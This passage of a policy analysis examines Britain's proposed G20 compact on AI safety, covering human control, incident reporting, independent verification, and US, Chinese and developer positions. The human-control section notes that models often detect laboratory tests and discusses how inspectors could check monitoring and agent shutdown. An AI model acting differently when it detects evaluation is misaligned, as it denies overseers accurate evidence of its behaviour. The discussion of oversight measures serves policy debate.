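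According to the institute's primer, progress could slow down or speed up. Mowshowitz, who expects the worst, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. He calculates that full self-improvement could be less than a year away, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. Burnham's case for an agreement does not depend on the most dramatic forecast. If models improve twice as fast and safety testing does not speed up, governments will know less about each new model, even while people remain in charge of the research.

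### What signatories would have to do

The Prime Minister's Office describes each of the four principles in a sentence, without saying who would have to do what. Byrne, whose committee published its own report on AI safety 12 days earlier, says Burnham took up many of its principles. The committee wanted laws with duties and penalties, but the compact has none so far.

Human control means that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. A government that took this seriously would have to make its developers show that they can monitor and stop their systems, including unreleased ones. Inspectors could check some of this by asking how many of a monitor's alerts a person reads, or by running an unannounced exercise to see how quickly staff can shut down a group of agents. Laboratory tests would be less convincing because models often detect them, so inspectors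 would also need records of how agents behave in real work.

The hardest undecided question is what a government must do when a developer cannot show that it has control. It could order the company to pause, but the principles do not mention pausing or slowing development. They also do not specify whether one AI monitoring another counts as human control. If it does, most developers could claim to comply already, but otherwise Anthropic would need many more people to read its agents' records.

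The transparency principle would require developers to share what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. This is the easiest principle to turn into a rule, because the EU's code of practice already has a timetable for reporting serious incidents. Governments could check compliance by comparing companies' reports with incidents that become public in other ways. If a victim reported an attack before the developer did, as Hugging Face did in July, the developer would have to explain the delay.

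Negotiators would still have to define an incident, decide who receives the reports, and decide how much a company may keep secret. In a letter published by UK Parliament after the Hugging Face attack, Chi Onwurah asked British ministers what reporting requirements applied to such cases. The UK will need a good answer to that question if it wants a G20 rule.

Within days of Burnham asking companies to be open about what they knew, one of the most cooperative of them refused to give Parliament information. On 27 November, Byrne had asked Anthropic about the parts of METR's report that the company had removed. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give Byrne's committee the full report, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. The second reason has some force, since publishing a method for speeding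 up AI research could worsen the problem Burnham wants to solve. But White (2026) accepted that withholding the information made METR's work hard to verify.

Independent verification means outside experts can check how developers manage their risks. This might work as it did at Anthropic, where the company gave METR internal data, METR reached its own conclusion, and the company decided what the public could read. A compact could improve on this by letting a government institute read the confidential parts and state whether they support the published findings. UK AISI is an obvious candidate. White's refusal to a parliamentary committee does not mean Anthropic would refuse the institute.

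The principle does not specify who would choose the experts, whether they could come from another country, or whether they could see models that a company uses only internally. The last omission is important because, according to ai-monitor, developers use their most capable models internally for months before any government tester sees them, and may never release some of them. If the experts could only examine models that were about to go on sale, they would miss the stage at which AI is building AI.

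The fourth principle is that AI should be a force for good, used for science and medicine and kept away from "bad actors". It would be the easiest principle to sign and would change the least. A signatory could comply by funding medical research and requiring developers to test their safeguards against misuse. Outsiders could check the safeguards, but almost any government could cite a hospital project as evidence that it had met the rest of the principle. Governments would also disagree about who the bad actors are, since some of the most capable cyberattackers work for G20 members.

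### How the G20 reaches agreement

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or court. A different member holds the presidency each year and sets the agenda, chairs the meetings and writes the first drafts. Officials called sherpas then negotiate for the leaders. A text normally needs every member's consent, so a single government can remove a sentence it dislikes. If talks fail, the presidency can publish a chair's statement in its own name and record who disagreed.

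The United States is due to hand the G20 presidency to Britain at the Miami summit in mid-December. Leaders will then meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). South Korea takes over the presidency in 2028. It ran the 2024 AI summit with Britain, so it may support the compact after Britain's year ends.

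The G20 cannot punish a member that breaks a promise, and it leaves systematic tracking of compliance to outsiders. One of these, the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, scores how far each member has complied with selected commitments, but a low score causes embarrassment at most.

G20 promises can still lead to binding rules when members put them into national law. In 2021 the leaders endorsed a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, and Britain, Japan and the EU legislated for it. The agreement allowed participating countries to collect tax that a company's home country had not charged. In January 2025 Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States, and Congress considered retaliatory taxes. That June the other G7 members agreed to exempt American companies from the main rules. An AI agreement that let Britain or the EU act against American developers could meet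 the same resistance.

### The accord Washington has already won

The G20 agreed on a different approach to AI three months before Burnham set out his principles. Under the American presidency, ministers meeting in North Carolina in early September backed the Carolina Principles, which discourage governments from creating new regulators for AI. According to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), the whole group supported the framework, including China and Russia.

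Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued there that governments should not treat every emerging technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem", according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wanted governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm. Both arguments count against the compact, because its main purpose is to prevent a loss of control that has not yet happened on a large scale.

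Ministers also announced two texts about the economy. A set of voluntary objectives (G20, 2026) encourages members to share information about training workers and adopting AI. Companies, universities and research bodies can support these objectives through *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), which presents AI as a source of productivity and industrial growth. Britain's proposal will therefore be the second AI "compact" to come before the G20 in little more than a year.

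| G20 text | Presidency | Main idea | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Principles, 2019 | Japan | Human-centred AI that is transparent, safe and accountable | Adopted, non-binding |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | United States | Avoid new AI regulators | Backed by ministers |
| AI Prosperity Objectives and Compact, September 2026 | United States | Skills and wider use of AI | Voluntary |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Britain | Human control, transparency, verification, AI for good | Proposed |

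The American accord shows that the G20 can still agree on AI when the text calls for less government. Washington can also cite it against Burnham, as Britain belongs to the group that backed it. Burnham could get around this by having the compact rely on existing authorities or on bodies like UK AISI, which is not a regulator, without the need for a new authority.

### What the United States and China might accept

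Judging by his speech, Trump is very unlikely to sign an agreement that gives an international body power over American companies. He might accept one under which each government checks its own developers, much as governments agreed at Bletchley. The United States has a testing centre, and its companies already work with METR. But such an agreement would give Britain no right to information about most of the models it is worried about.

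Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, may be more interested. Congress could require American developers to do much of what the compact proposes, which would put its principles into effect where they matter most. The president would still decide what the United States signed at the G20.

China's support for the Carolina Principles suggests that it will join a G20 text on AI if the text requires little of it. China's suspicion of safety rules is a bigger obstacle. The Star reports that in early September a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV called leading American models "distorted", accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over the technology, and singled out Anthropic. Much of UK AISI's evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Chinese officials could easily see standards based on it as American rather than British.

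Beijing would probably accept a sentence about human control. It signed the Bletchley Declaration and has accepted the same principle for nuclear weapons. Getting it to agree to verification would be much harder because it objects to outside access. It can also promote its own approach through the UN and its new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could help or hurt Burnham. If the channel works, Britain could propose extending it to the rest of the G20 as part of the transparency principle. But the two countries may prefer to keep such a sensitive matter between themselves, and would then have little need for Britain as a broker.

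### Support from developers

Some people who build frontier models want more than Burnham has proposed. According to Kahn, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September that he hoped for a slowdown, even as the company reported progress in automating research. That month Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged companies to "pace the frontier". In the week after Burnham's appearance, Amodei published five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement that would keep people involved, as White told Byrne.

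A speed limit would go further than any of the four principles, and Amodei wants it in law, whereas Britain is putting off legislation. A leading developer may support regulation for selfish reasons, since it could gain from rules that slow its rivals. But it could also reasonably want a common rule because, without one, competitors would overtake any company that slowed down alone.

Anthropic has described the danger fairly consistently. Its earlier article, *When AI builds itself*, says that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The company is still automating its research, and its engineers deliver eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

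The rest of the industry is divided. Huang and Elon Musk, whose businesses include the developer xAI, endorsed the American approach in North Carolina. Musk said strict intervention would hold back progress and AI could expand the world economy by 20 to 30 percent, according to TechRepublic. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. Their companies are the developers most likely to agree with him, and a compact that only they supported would leave out companies that compete with them.

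### The French-hosted meeting and Japan's interests

France has also been trying to organise governments on AI. At the online meeting France hosted on 9 November, Sanae Takaichi warned about cyberattacks and loss of control, and Burnham gave a very similar diagnosis three weeks later.

Britain promised in June to support the AI summit that Takaichi wants to host. That was before Burnham took office and proposed the compact, so Japan did not promise to support him in return. The two plans could easily help each other. A G20 text would give Japan's summit something to put into practice, and the summit would give Britain a place to continue the work after its presidency. The plans could also compete for the same ministers' time.

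Japan has more experience than Britain of getting an AI text through the G20. At the Osaka summit in 2019, leaders adopted non-binding AI Principles covering inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability (G20 Research Group, 2024). The G20 Research Group was still citing them in its compliance work five years later. The United States, where Trump was also president at the time, and China both accepted the principles, which were general, drew on existing OECD work and did not threaten any company's plans.

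Takaichi's government could offer the Hiroshima code as a starting point for the transparency principle, since American companies already report under it. But China may not want to adopt a G7 text. Japan would also have to decide whether to give its officials the powers needed for verification.

### A year is a long time in AI

Burnham acknowledged to the Liaison Committee that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, The Straits Times reported. METR's estimate gives an idea of the cost. If models keep improving at twice the earlier rate, the 12 months between his announcement and the Manchester summit will bring as much progress as 24 months used to:

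12 months × 2 = 24 months

The low end of METR's range gives about 16 months, and the high end about 36. The speed may also change, since automating research is meant to make it faster. A text written in early 2027 that names particular tests or abilities could be out of date by the time leaders sign it.

Britain can do some of the work before the Manchester summit. UK AISI's proposed international standards should be ready for discussion by the Miami summit, ministers will meet during 2027, and Switzerland hosts the next AI summit that year. Companies could start reporting incidents in a common format before governments agree on the final wording. An early start would give leaders in Manchester a working system to approve, which is easier to defend against objections than a plan. It would also leave something in place if the summit failed.

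A serious accident could change the schedule and make a draft prepared in advance valuable. But ministers in a hurry could just as easily respond with separate national measures, such as the American order that cut off foreign users in June.

### A text for everyone or for the willing

Britain will have to choose how much to give up for American and Chinese signatures. India won both for the New Delhi Declaration by asking for very little. Britain could probably get a similar text through the G20, with general support for human control and a long passage on science and medicine. Such an agreement would show that Britain can still bring rivals together, but it wouldn't require companies to change anything.

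A smaller group could agree on much more. Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and the EU might set a deadline for incident reports, recognise one another's tests and jointly ask developers for access. The United States recently boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg, and the leaders who attended adopted a declaration over its objections, though Argentina did not endorse it. But a declaration without the United States is less useful on frontier AI than on most subjects, because the companies are American. The European market would give the group some power over them. Britain would risk another trade dispute by using that power while it is still trying to revive its technology deal with the United States.

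Jones, the former minister, wants to go further and negotiate a multinational treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. AJ Bell reports that he wrote to the prime minister and the heads of the UN and the OECD about it. A treaty could bind its members, which the compact cannot do. But it would take years to negotiate and ratify, and the countries where most of the developers are might not join.

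The Seoul summit of 2024 produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies, which suggests a way to combine a broad text with a stronger one. In Manchester, every G20 member could endorse the principle of human control, and a willing group could also agree to rules on incidents and testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could then promise to follow those rules wherever they operate, even if their governments had not signed.

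The US government could hardly object to inviting companies to support a G20 text voluntarily, because its own AI Prosperity Compact does the same. It could still object to the content and put pressure on companies that signed. The commitments would be most useful if they covered the models that companies use internally and let an outside institute read the evidence. Anthropic's reply to Byrne suggests that even a friendly developer would negotiate hard over that outside access.
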